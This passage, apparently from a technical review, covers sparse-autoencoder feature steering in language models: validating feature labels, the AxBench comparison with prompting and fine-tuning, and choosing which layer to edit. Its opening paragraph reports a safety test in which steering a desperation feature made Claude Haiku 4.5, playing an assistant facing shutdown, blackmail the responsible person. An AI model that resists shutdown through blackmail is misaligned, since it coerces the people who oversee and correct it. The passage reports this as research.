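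The same method helped with a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 plays an assistant that faces shutdown and can blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Turning up that feature led the model to blackmail, while turning up the others did not.

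### One feature at many strengths

Steering at one strength can confirm a feature's label even when the label would fail at another strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) propose testing each feature on a grid. The columns are positive and negative steering strengths, and the rows are the feature alone, the feature with related ones, and random directions that disturb the residual stream by the same amount.

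One feature in Qwen3 1.7B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active when the model said things like "I don't have personal thoughts". Without steering, the model included a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Turning the feature up lowered that rate, when it should have kept it high. At a strength of 500, roughly a third of the typical length of the residual-stream vector, the rate fell to 34.4%, and the model often described itself as deep in contemplation. At 1,000, the rate fell to zero.

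However, only 12 of the 96 answers at this strength had a varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrases, compared with 89 without steering. A standard check for short outputs and repeated words flagged none of the 96, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend also measuring how varied the vocabulary is.

A feature with a similar label in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Turning this disclaimer feature down reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from its label. But the share of answers written as a collective "we" also rose from 5.6% to 100%, which the label gave no reason to expect. The text stayed as varied as before.

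Steering several features together can reveal roles that no single-feature test shows. In Qwen, suppressing any one of three features, for philosophy of mind, disclaimers and wonder, left a tomato soup recipe intact. Suppressing all three at the same strength sometimes left only the recipe's format, filled with meaningless codes. Such codes appeared in 7 of 72 texts on various subjects, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the residual stream equally and none of 360 for other sets of three features. The evidence from Llama 3.1 8B is weaker, because suppressing a single feature with an equally large edit did about as much damage as suppressing three.

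How often labels mislead in this way is unknown. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features and found no further cases, but their rule also missed the disclaimer feature, and steering strong enough to change the model's style usually made the text break down.

### Using a feature's neighbours

When a dictionary splits one concept among several features, ranking them by activation may select only some of them. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that steer with a hundred or more features at once. In each of 32 trials, they replaced the lower half of a top-100 list with random picks from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the original list.

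Their own method starts with the highest-ranked features and adds those with the most similar decoder directions, at reduced strength. It improved results in all 24 combinations of two models, three tasks and four ranking methods. The largest gain was in making Llama 2 7B less toxic, where the success rate rose from 80.8% to 85.3%, but half the gains were below 1.3 percentage points. Features with similar directions do not always have similar labels. A feature for medical test results had a neighbour for punctuation marks with a cosine similarity of 0.44, while features for anger and profanity had a similarity of only 0.20.

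A feature's neighbours also affect how strongly a researcher has to steer. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the lowest strength at which a feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features with many neighbours, meaning other features with similar decoder directions, tended to need less strength. The rank correlation was −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B, between −0.16 and −0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B, and about zero among the features that worked in Qwen3 8B. In Gemma, the neighbours of easily steered features pointed much more towards refusal, so steering one feature probably strengthened several refusal features at once.

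That could also make an edit less specific. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured 300 features in each of four models and found that statistics available before steering helped predict how consistent a feature's effect would be and how much it would disturb other features. But the most useful statistic differed between models. For example, crowding was the best predictor in GPT-2 small, while in Pythia 70M the best predictor of the disturbance was the range of output words a feature promotes. Anyone making such a forecast would therefore have to refit it for each model and dictionary.

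### AI agents searching for features

In SAEScientist-Bench, Tan and colleagues asked 10 AI agents to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or job postings, in a dictionary of 131,072 features from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The agents could write texts and see which features those texts activated, but they could not try steering, so the benchmark tests how well they can choose features from detection alone.

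The best agent found features that detected concepts well, but they steered much less effectively than reference features chosen by experts. On a 100-point scale for separating texts with the concept from texts without it, the agent averaged 92.9 and the reference features averaged 98.9. Their steering scores were 31.5 and 57.8, on a scale that measures how much more of the concept a judge model finds in steered text than in unsteered or randomly steered text. The comparison favours the reference features because some came from public steering presets and were already known to work.

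Testing features on near misses helped the agents avoid wrong labels. Claude Opus 5 found a feature with an activation of 33 on sentences about cats, but the feature also reached 44 on "Copycat killer" and 25 on "Catalytic converter". Opus 5 rejected it because it was detecting the letters "cat". Opus 5 did worse on Portuguese, where it chose a feature that was more active on the English control text than on the Portuguese original. Steering with that feature had no effect.

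A feature did not need to activate strongly to steer well. The Portuguese feature that GPT-5.6 Sol found had an activation of only 7 on one of Sol's test sentences, while the expert feature, which Kimi K3 also found, reached 26 on one of Kimi's. Yet Sol's feature scored 88.8 on steering, slightly above the expert feature's 85.0. An agent that chose the most active feature would have missed Sol's.

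### An order of checks

Nobody seems to have tested all these checks together, but their costs suggest an order:

1. Compare texts that contain the concept with near misses, such as "copycat" for cats or an English text about Portugal for Portuguese. Keep several candidates, including weakly active ones.
2. List the output words that each candidate promotes and, if dictionaries for later layers exist, the later features it connects to. Words that usually *follow* the concept's name are a warning sign.
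3. Compute the gradient on the prompts of interest, provided there is a specific answer to measure. Use it to compare candidates, not to set the strength.
4. Turn each candidate up once on a neutral prompt and measure the output score or the change in $C_k$. For a trait with no obvious vocabulary, don't reject a feature for a low output score alone.
5. Steer the remaining candidates at several positive and negative strengths, on both relevant and unrelated prompts, and compare them with random directions of the same size. Measure the variety of the vocabulary and read some of the texts.
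6. If a promising feature has too little effect, add its closest neighbours and repeat the fifth check, since the combination may have effects that none of its members has alone.

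## How do dictionary features compare with prompting, fine-tuning and other steering methods?

A user can get a model to write about bridges without a dictionary of features, by asking in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model on texts about bridges. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with both methods and with several other ways of editing activations. SAE steering performed far worse than prompting, and also worse than a simpler steering vector. Later papers dispute the size of the gap.

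### How AxBench scores an answer

AxBench takes its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features. Each of its four tasks covers 500 concepts and uses one layer of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B or 9B. Each concept has 144 training texts. GPT-4o mini wrote half of them to include the concept, and the other half are ordinary answers from the Gemma model.

In the steering test, the model answers 10 everyday instructions per concept at 14 strengths. Five of the instructions serve to choose the best strength for that concept, and the other five provide the score. A language model acts as judge and gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (*c*), how well it fits the instruction (*i*) and how fluent it is (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

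$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. In one answer that Jørgensen and Hansen published, the model had a "China" feature turned up and responded to a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0 overall, whereas an ordinary average would be 1. In another, with an "alcohol" feature turned up, the model gave the French for "good evening" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. That answer got 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 2 for the instruction, for an overall score of 1.5.

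The lowest score above zero is 1, which an answer gets when every rating is 1. If a method averages 0.2, at least 80% of its answers therefore scored zero.

### The original results

For prompting, GPT-4o mini writes an instruction for each concept, and this instruction goes before the user's. The fine-tuning methods include LoRA, which trains small matrices that modify the model's weights, and LoReFT, which leaves the weights unchanged and trains a small transformation of the activations.

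Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and adds a multiple of the result to the residual stream:

$$w = \operatorname{mean}(h^{+}) - \operatorname{mean}(h^{-})$$

Templeton and colleagues had tried the same recipe on Claude 3 Sonnet, but with only one or two texts on each side.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one vector *w* to detect the concept and produce it at the same time. During training, the size of the edit is the average of the *k* strongest detections in the text:

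$$h' = h + \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top } k} \text{ReLU}(h_j \cdot w)\right) w$$

Training adjusts *w* so that this edit makes the texts about the concept more probable.

The table gives the results for the Gemma 2 9B concepts from layer 20, which is at 50% depth. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method scored higher than the SAE, with ties counted as half.

| Method | Average score | Win rate against the SAE |
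|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 97.6% |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 88.6% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 83.6% |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 79.9% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 64.3% |
| SAE | 0.191 | – |

The SAE's score of 0.191 may overstate its steering effect, because an unsteered model can score above zero if its answer happens to include the concept. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports 0.169 for an unsteered Gemma model on 50 AxBench concepts. The set-ups differ, so this is only a rough baseline, but it suggests that steering with the average SAE feature in AxBench raised the judge's score very little.

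Still, four other activation methods scored lower than the SAE at this layer, including a linear probe (0.108), whose direction comes from a classifier trained to recognise the concept.

Wu and colleagues also used the 144 labelled texts to choose SAE features. For each concept, they chose the feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it, instead of the one Neuronpedia had labelled with the concept. The chance that a feature ranks a text with the concept above one without it rose from 63% to 92%, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.191 to 0.186. This fits the weak link that Arad and colleagues later found between how well a feature detects a concept and how well it produces it.

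Prompting's lead also depends on the model. In Gemma 2 2B, prompting scored about 0.7, roughly level with LoReFT. Prompting improved far more than the SAE did in the larger 9B model, which is presumably better at following instructions.

### Whether AxBench is fair to dictionaries

Taking the concepts from the SAE's own feature labels both helps and hurts it. It helps because the dictionary then has a feature for every concept. A user with their own list would do worse, since some of their concepts might have no feature. Even the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had none for about 40% of London's boroughs.

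Feature labels can be wrong, and wrong labels lower only the SAE's score. If Neuronpedia labels a feature "apple trees" when it really responds to orchards in legal documents, GPT-4o mini still writes 72 texts about apple trees, and difference-in-means learns a direction for apple trees from them. The SAE feature steers the model towards something else and gets a zero for the concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract content, and that the SAE's poor result is at least partly due to poor labels.

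Prompting also has an advantage, because Google trained the model to follow prompts. Jørgensen and Hansen say this can make the comparison seem unfair. The comparison is fair enough for someone choosing a method, since the model they want to steer has had that training.

### Dropping features with low output scores

Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE test, keeping only the concepts whose features had an output score above a threshold. A high output score means that turning the feature up makes its own top words more likely. With the strictest threshold, the average at layer 20 was 0.546, and they claim a nearly threefold improvement over the 0.191 in AxBench.

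The filter explains only part of that gain. Arad and colleagues' own run without a filter already scored 0.293, so the filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at its strictest threshold. The rise was uneven, with scores of 0.325, 0.373, 0.338 and 0.546 from the loosest threshold to the strictest. Arad and colleagues suggest that their higher score without a filter came from different test instructions, because AxBench had not released the ones it sampled, or from instability in the judge.

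The prompting score was easier to reproduce than the SAE score. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports 1.079 for a rerun with newly written prompts averaging 93 tokens. Two SAE runs of nominally the same test differ by 0.10, close to the published gap of 0.13 between the SAE and difference-in-means, so difference-in-means may not be better at this layer. Variation between runs is much too small to explain prompting's lead.

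A more serious problem is that the filter removes concepts from the test, because each AxBench concept has only one feature and is dropped when that feature fails. If the filtered and unfiltered averages come from the same answers, the filter must have removed at least 46% of the concepts. Otherwise the unfiltered average would be above 0.293 even if every removed concept had scored zero. Arad and colleagues dropped these concepts only for the SAE, so the ReFT-r1 and LoRA scores still cover all 500. Concepts with an obvious vocabulary are probably easier for every method, so a fair comparison would rescore the other methods on the same subset.

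In practice, the filter tells a user which features to avoid. It does not help someone who needs a concept whose only feature fails.

### Relabelling features with forum tags

Jørgensen and Hansen kept AxBench's scoring but replaced its labels with their Stack Exchange tags. A feature counts as predicting a tag if it is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They scored each match by a version of the F1 score, which is high only if the feature predicts the tag for most posts that have it and rarely for others. They then discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches in each forum. The forums covered subjects such as cooking, law, physics and sports.

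With these features and labels, steering in several forums scored close to what AxBench reports for LoRA but below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen used layers 17 and 32, about 43% and 79% of the way through the model, and chose layer 17 only after tuning the method on layer 32.

They also tested 100 random features with the original Neuronpedia labels and got results largely consistent with AxBench, so their higher scores don't come from a more lenient test. When they restored the original labels to the features their method had selected, those features still steered better than random ones. Part of the gain therefore comes from choosing better features rather than describing them better.

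Jørgensen and Hansen list choosing a separate strength for each feature as a further improvement, because they understood AxBench to have used one strength for all. But Wu and colleagues write that they too chose the strength separately for every concept, so this can't explain much of the gain. Jørgensen and Hansen did, however, use 20 instructions per feature instead of 10, which should make the choice more reliable.

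The comparison with LoRA has the same weakness as Arad and colleagues' comparison. LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts, and nobody trained LoRA on the forum tags. Jørgensen and Hansen did rerun prompting, and it scored clearly higher on the tags than on the old labels, perhaps because a tag like "baseball" is easier to understand than many automatic labels. LoRA might have improved as well. The evidence supports the claim that AxBench underestimated SAE features, but not that they match LoRA on the same task.

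The method also failed on Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope dictionaries, so the result may depend on the model or the dictionary.

The selected features scored nearly as high as prompting on the concept rating, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and instruction following. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in a product.

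The judge may have scored some answers too low. When a "Spain" feature made the model write a code example with Spanish text, the judge gave the answer 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

### Trained vectors have closed more of the gap

The baselines also improved while SAE steering was catching up with the older ones. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which trains a steering vector on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. The training aims to make the answer with the concept more likely when the vector is added, and to do the opposite when its direction is removed. RePS scored 0.892 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, against 1.075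 for prompting. On Gemma 3 27B, prompting still scored higher, at 1.547 against 1.269.

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measured the difference between a model's activations on the same answer with and without a steering instruction. The instruction changed the activations at some tokens a lot and at others hardly at all. Most steering methods instead add the same vector at every token. Clamping a feature to a value *c* has nearly the same effect at the high values people usually choose, because $c - f_i(x)$ is nearly the same at every token when *c* is far above the feature's natural activation.

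They therefore trained an edit whose size depends on the token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(h \cdot w + b)\,z$$

Here *z* is the steering direction, and *w* and *b* determine how strongly to apply it. The best versions compared favourably with prompting on AxBench, so editing activations is probably not inherently worse than prompting. However, *z* is learned by training on successful prompts rather than taken from a dictionary.

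*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a wider test. It compared 23 methods, including SAE features, difference-in-means and the method of Heyman and Vandeputte, on the two Gemma 2 models, and measured damage to other abilities as well as success with the concept. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. Methods that trained their edit tended to offer a better trade-off than methods that didn't, such as SAE features and difference-in-means.

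### Tasks where dictionary features did better

AxBench covers only one kind of task, inserting a concept into an answer to an unrelated instruction. Dictionary features have done better on some other tasks.

The best result against prompting comes from Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. The model had to ask one question about a debate topic such as compulsory voting, and the aim was to control what type of question it asked. Morise built a steering vector for each type from 100 features. To choose them, he compared how often each feature fires in two sets of texts. If it fires with probability *p* in one set and *q* in the other, the difference is

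$$j = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

With base-2 logarithms, *j* is 0 when the feature fires equally often in both sets and 1 when it always fires in one and never in the other. The method estimates how adding a vector would change the firing rates of all features. It then adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the total difference from the target texts. It skips features that would push the firing rates too far from those of questions in general.

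The table shows the percentage of Gemma 2 9B's questions that a judge model assigned to the intended type.

| Type of question | Prompting | Features at layer 20 | Features at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 97.5% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Causes | 94.0% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Scope | 25.5% | 64.0% | 92.5% |
| Consequences | 100% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Implementation | 75.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Evidence | 91.0% | 76.0% | 99.5% |
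| Alternatives | 91.0% | 96.5% | 94.0% |

The features won on five of the seven types at layer 31 and on four at layer 20. Morise counted only settings with a format score of at least 4.9 out of 5, so nearly all the questions were well formed. Some wins are tiny, since 95% and 94% differ by only two questions on 200 test topics. The large wins are for scope and implementation.

The set-up favoured the features in two ways. Each feature score is the best from 34 combinations of strength and a limit on how far a feature may push the model from ordinary questions. The judge that scored the questions had also filtered the texts used to build the vectors, using the same definitions of the seven types. The vectors could therefore reflect how this judge applies the label "scope", whereas a prompt may have conveyed a slightly different idea. This could explain part of prompting's 25.5%. Morise also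 needed more than 10,000 labelled texts for each type, about 70 times as many as AxBench provides per concept.

Other successes are against activation methods, not prompting:

- Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered with a single feature related to reasoning and reduced the strength from token to token, because a constant strength often made the model repeat one word. The feature beat a difference of average activations on mathematics benchmarks and matched it on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions. Xie compares the effect to adding a guiding token to the text, so a short prompt might do the same job.
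- *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steers answers towards levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking skills that teachers use, running from remembering to creating. Under AxBench's scoring, optimising sparse features in the middle layers gave the best result on five of the six levels. The margin over optimising ordinary activations was sometimes very small, as with 1.399 against 1.389 for "evaluate".

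Wu and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which SAE features offered the best available trade-off for stopping a model from writing regular expressions (text-search patterns) in code.

In all these cases, the researchers targeted one narrow behaviour and worked on choosing features or adjusting the steering strength, whereas AxBench used whichever feature had the label for the concept.

### Reasons to steer with features anyway

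A dictionary is trained on unlabelled text, so it needs no labelled examples of a concept. This advantage matters less when someone can name the concept, because examples are then cheap to generate. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per generated example, so the 144 texts for one concept cost under a cent. They trained difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 vectors for all 16,000 labels in a Gemma Scope dictionary. The advantage matters more for concepts that nobody would have thought to write examples of, such as Claude 3 Sonnet's internal-conflict feature. The better SAE results also used labels, which reduces the advantage. Morise used thousands of labelled texts, and Jørgensen and Hansen relied on tags from forum users.

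Steering can also test whether a feature's label is right, which prompting cannot do. A prompt about baseball can show that the model can discuss baseball, but not what any feature does. Jørgensen and Hansen consider this a good reason for researchers to keep using SAEs even though prompting steers better. AxBench's score of 0.191, which is poor for a control method, is also evidence that automatic labels seldom predict how a feature will change an answer.

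Editing activations does not depend on the model following instructions. In the RePS experiments, Wu and colleagues tried to suppress 20 kinds of behaviour while users told the model to ignore its system prompt, the instructions an operator gives it. In Gemma 3 27B, the best system prompt scored 0.275 out of 2, and the RePS vector scored 0.734. Prompts did worse in larger models, which are better at following instructions, including the user's instruction to ignore earlier ones. In another test, on 100 concepts, users' requests pushed the model towards a concept that the system prompt prohibited, and prompting did better than the RePS vector, by 1.258 to 1.031.

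Those were trained vectors, so the result only suggests that SAE features would hold up in the same way. The evidence is more direct for base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions. The codebook experiments steered the topics of two such models. Given a request to write about football, these models would just have continued the text.

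## Which layer should be edited, and can it be chosen in advance?

Most comparisons between SAE features and other methods fixed the layer beforehand, usually near 50% depth. If another layer would have worked better, the published scores are too low. The evidence on depth conflicts. Scores for individual features are higher in late layers, but several tests of steered text gave better results in earlier ones. Researchers have found ways to narrow the choice before steering, but they developed these methods for vectors built from many examples, and nobody seems to have shown that the methods work for single SAE features.

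### Late layers have the highest output scores

In both Gemma 2 models that Arad and colleagues tested, typical features in the first half of the layers had high input scores but near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low.

These results suggest that typical middle-layer features are poor targets for editing, but some do have a strong effect on the next word. At 54% depth in Gemma 2 2B, one feature had an output score of 0.387. Its list contained forms of "enter", but turning it up made the model repeatedly insert "into".

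### Earlier layers did better on AxBench

AxBench scores whole answers and covers two layers in each Gemma 2 model. The table shows the average scores Wu and colleagues report, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | 2B model, 42% depth | 2B model, 81% depth | 9B model, 50% depth | 9B model, 76% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
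| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |

All three steering methods did better at the earlier layer. This isn't because the later layer's concepts were harder. Each layer's concepts come from its own dictionary, so the two sets could differ in difficulty, but prompting, which doesn't edit a layer, scored almost the same on both sets in the 9B model and slightly better on the later set in the 2B model.

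Stronger edits made answers follow the instruction less well at every layer, but their effect on the concept score depended on depth. At the earlier layers, the score rose up to a point and then fell as strength increased. At the later layers, it kept rising over most of the range.

For SAE features, the advantage of the earlier layer is much less certain. When Arad and colleagues reran the test on the 9B model without filtering features, layer 31 (76% depth) scored 0.387 and layer 20 (50% depth) scored 0.293. Layer 31 also did better at the three looser thresholds for the output score. Layer 20 did better only at the strictest threshold, by 0.546 to 0.470.

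Output scores are lower in the middle layers, so the strictest threshold probably removes more features at layer 20, and that layer's score of 0.546 may come from a small group of unusually good features. The choice of edit strengths could partly explain why the two unfiltered runs disagree. The concept score was still rising with strength at the later layers, so a run that includes stronger edits could favour layer 31.

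Morise's 100-feature SAE vectors for controlling question types also scored higher at the later layer, 31, than at layer 20 for six of the seven types. AxBench supports earlier layers for ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means, but the evidence for SAE features is mixed.

### Why the two kinds of evidence can disagree

The output score suits late layers because its word list comes from the logit lens, which leaves out what later layers do with a feature. For a middle-layer feature, the list may contain the wrong words, so the feature could change the text exactly as its label describes and still score near zero.

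Arad and colleagues point out that many early features have coherent lists, even in the first two layers. But their early-layer features show that a coherent list can contain the words a feature detects rather than the words it produces.

The output score also misses changes in behaviour that don't involve the listed words, and it covers only the next token. AxBench evaluates whether the answer expresses the concept, using up to 128 tokens.

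An edit at an earlier layer leaves more layers after it that can respond. ReFT-r1's training can adapt its direction to those later layers, whereas SAE training does not use them. A middle-layer SAE feature may therefore have more potential for steering than one near the output, but also be harder to identify. This would fit the high score of the strictly filtered features at layer 20, although no experiment has tested the explanation directly.

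### The best layer varies by task and model

Some experiments with other steering vectors compare more layers. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) built vectors for four behaviours, each from 20 contrasting pairs of examples. They tested three layers for each behaviour in each of three models. The table gives the best layer and its approximate depth when each vector was restricted to directions in which small changes have little effect on the output.

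| Behaviour | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 21 (75%) | 16 (50%) | 15 (47%) |
| Correcting a user's misconception | 14 (50%) | 14 (44%) | 19 (59%) |
| Respectful replies to provocation | 10 (36%) | 20 (63%) | 21 (66%) |
| Refusing harmful requests | 20 (71%) | 10 (31%) | 8 (25%) |

Azizi and colleagues conclude that steering works best at middle to late layers for sentiment and at middle layers for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. For toxicity and refusal, the best layer depends on the model.

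However, the candidate layers also differed. For refusal in Mistral, the only candidates were layers 8, 10 and 12, so no middle or late layer could have been chosen. For sycophancy in the same model, the only candidates were layers 19 to 21. In 8 of the 12 cases, the best layer was the earliest or latest one tested, so a layer outside that range might have done better.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, scanned every layer in four models, including the same three, for seven behaviours such as sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Within each model, the best layers for these behaviours fell in a narrow band: 11 to 13 in Llama 2 7B, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 8B, 13 to 15 in Mistral and 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5. Qwen's band is at 63% to 70% depth, while the other three are between 35% and 52%. On this evidence, the best layer depends more on the model than on the behaviour. Azizi and colleagues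 did not test the layer that Raj found best for refusal in Mistral.

But Raj chose layers by how the model answered two-option questions. All seven behaviours were therefore tested with the same kind of choice, which could make their best layers look more alike than they would in ordinary writing.

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), Robertson, Zhu and colleagues steered open-ended text towards 20 concepts, from maritime language to self-deprecation, in each of three models. In Gemma 3 27B, the best layer for 16 of the 20 concepts was between 45% and 55% of the way through the model. In Gemma 2 2B, it was between 54% and 73% for 15 concepts and in the last three layers for four. The best layers had a wider spread in Llama 3.3 70B, with 19 between 30% and 56%.

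The exception in Llama was professional tone, for which editing worked best at layer 5 of 80. The best layer for this tone was 2 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and 49 of 62 in Gemma 3 27B. A chat model already sounds fairly professional, so a weak edit at any of many layers might get a high score.

These results make the middle layers a good place to start, but 50% depth can still be wrong for a particular model or concept. The results come from average differences between activations on contrasting examples. An SAE feature exists only in one layer's dictionary, so changing layers also means choosing a different feature.

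### Ranking layers by how well examples agree

Robertson and colleagues predict good layers from the activations that contrasting prompts produce. For each concept, they combine 100 questions with five pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair asks for the concept and the other asks for its opposite. This gives 500 activation differences per layer, taken at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates any text.

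They scale each difference to length one and call the result $\hat v_i$. The layer's alignment is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of differences:

$$A(\ell) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \hat v_i \cdot \hat v_j$$

With $N = 500$, this averages 124,750 comparisons. Alignment is 1 if every question gives the same direction and near 0 if the directions are unrelated. A high value suggests that one vector can represent the concept for many questions.

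They then searched for a good combination of layer and strength, using an optimiser that learns from earlier trials. They compared a search over all layers with a search over only the 15 with the highest alignment. The restriction reduced the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of a run's best score from 13.7 to 8.2, and final scores were almost unchanged on average.

Each trial generates and grades 100 answers, which takes about four and a half minutes with the Gemma models. At that speed, the saving is about 25 minutes per concept. Calculating alignment needs only one pass over each of 1,000 prompts and generates no text.

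The score being optimised is the average of concept and coherence ratings, each out of 100. A fluent answer that ignores the concept can therefore score about 50, so reaching 95% of the best score is easier than it would be under AxBench's scoring.

The restriction noticeably worsened steering for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept. For the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma 2 2B, alignment was highest in early layers, but steering worked best at layers 24 and 25. Excluding those layers reduced steering performance by 9.14 points. Robertson and colleagues could predict many such failures by also calculating alignment from the model's answers. If the two rankings of layers barely agreed, they searched the top 15 layers from both. This reduced the failures from 8 to 4, and the search included the best layer in 83% of cases, up from 75%.

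They compared their method with searching all layers, but not with simply searching the 15 layers closest to the middle. According to their lists of best layers, those 15 would include the best layer in about 70% of cases. This rough comparison suggests that alignment adds little on average to starting in the middle. It probably helps more in Llama 3.3 70B, where the middle 15 layers contain only 9 of the 20 best ones.

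The same activations can be used to predict that a concept will be difficult to steer at any layer. Robertson and colleagues divide the agreement between prompts for the same question by the overall agreement. A high ratio means the concept's direction changes from question to question. Concepts with higher ratios had lower best scores (rank correlation −0.46) and tended to need more trials.

### What curvature can and can't predict

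Azizi and colleagues start from the observation that small changes to a steering vector can have large, erratic effects. They define a loss *L* that is low when the model begins its answer with a suitable word, such as "I" for "I can't help with that". Then they calculate how the slope of this loss changes as the steering vector *v* changes:

$$H = \nabla_v^2 L(v)$$

This matrix of second derivatives is called a Hessian. Its eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value are sharp directions, in which a small step can greatly change the model's output, and those whose eigenvalues are smallest are flat directions, in which the output changes little.

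Estimating the Hessian takes about 40 seconds per layer on one GPU. To choose a layer, Azizi and colleagues keep only the part of the vector in the flat directions, steer with it on a small validation set, and pick the layer where it least often pushes the model the wrong way. They use the Hessian to clean up the vector, but they still have to steer the model to choose a layer.

Curvature alone is a weak guide to which layer to edit. One measure is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, which is high when the model is much more sensitive in some directions than in others. Picking the layer with the lowest ratio would have found the best of the three candidates in 6 of the 12 cases, with a tie in a seventh, compared with an average of 4 for random guessing.

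It is hard to tell how well the full method works, because Azizi and colleagues did not compare its choices with a scan of every layer. The percentages they list next to the best layers, which they call rates of steering the wrong way, appear to be depths, because 10 of the 12 equal the layer number divided by the number of layers.

Their results show that a poor vector can make the choice of layer look more important than it is. In one test, the unsteered Llama model refused 62% of harmful requests. The ordinary vector was meant to raise this rate but lowered it to between 24% and 52%, depending on the layer. After the researchers removed the vector's sharp part, the rate was 74% to 76% at every layer they tested.

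### Choosing layers for a change of language

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) is the only one of these methods that uses SAEs. It aims to change which language Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B write in. For each of 21 languages, it subtracts the average SAE activations on the other languages from the average on that language. It steers with this difference, which changes many features at once rather than a single feature.

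The method calculates the correlations between all the language vectors at each layer. If $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of this correlation matrix, then

$$f = \frac{\max_j \lambda_j}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad s = 1 - f$$

The paper uses *f* to measure what the languages share and *s* to measure how distinct they are. It recommends layers where the two are equal, which means *f* is 0.5 because they sum to 1. The paper treats this threshold as a working definition and does not claim it is the best one.

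The same calculation works on ordinary residual-stream activations, so researchers can choose layers before training any SAEs. The selected layers were 14 and 23 in Gemma (36% and 57% depth) and 15 in Llama (50%). On translation and summarisation, steering gave the best overall balance between using the intended language and writing well at the same two layers in Gemma and between layers 13 and 15 in Llama.

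The best layer to edit was different when the prompt was already in the language that the edit promoted. In that case, quality in Llama kept improving as the edit moved towards the last layers, while Gemma did better with edits at earlier layers. The rule therefore helps in choosing a layer for switching languages, but not for strengthening the language already in use.

Training one SAE took about three hours on one H100 processor. At that rate, training SAEs for all 42 layers of Gemma would take about 126 hours, compared with six for the two recommended layers. The rule saves less time with public dictionaries and is also less reliable with them. With Gemma Scope, other layers sometimes worked as well as the recommended ones or better.

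With Llama Scope, *f* never reached the balance point and steering had almost no benefit at any layer. Jørgensen and Hansen's feature selection method had also failed with Llama Scope. The rule may therefore help detect an unsuitable dictionary before anyone tries steering with it.

### Testing every layer and then fixing the choice

Scanning every layer avoids having to predict the best one, but it can overfit. The layer that scores highest on a small set of questions may do so partly by chance. Raj uses separate data for building the vectors, choosing the settings and testing the result.

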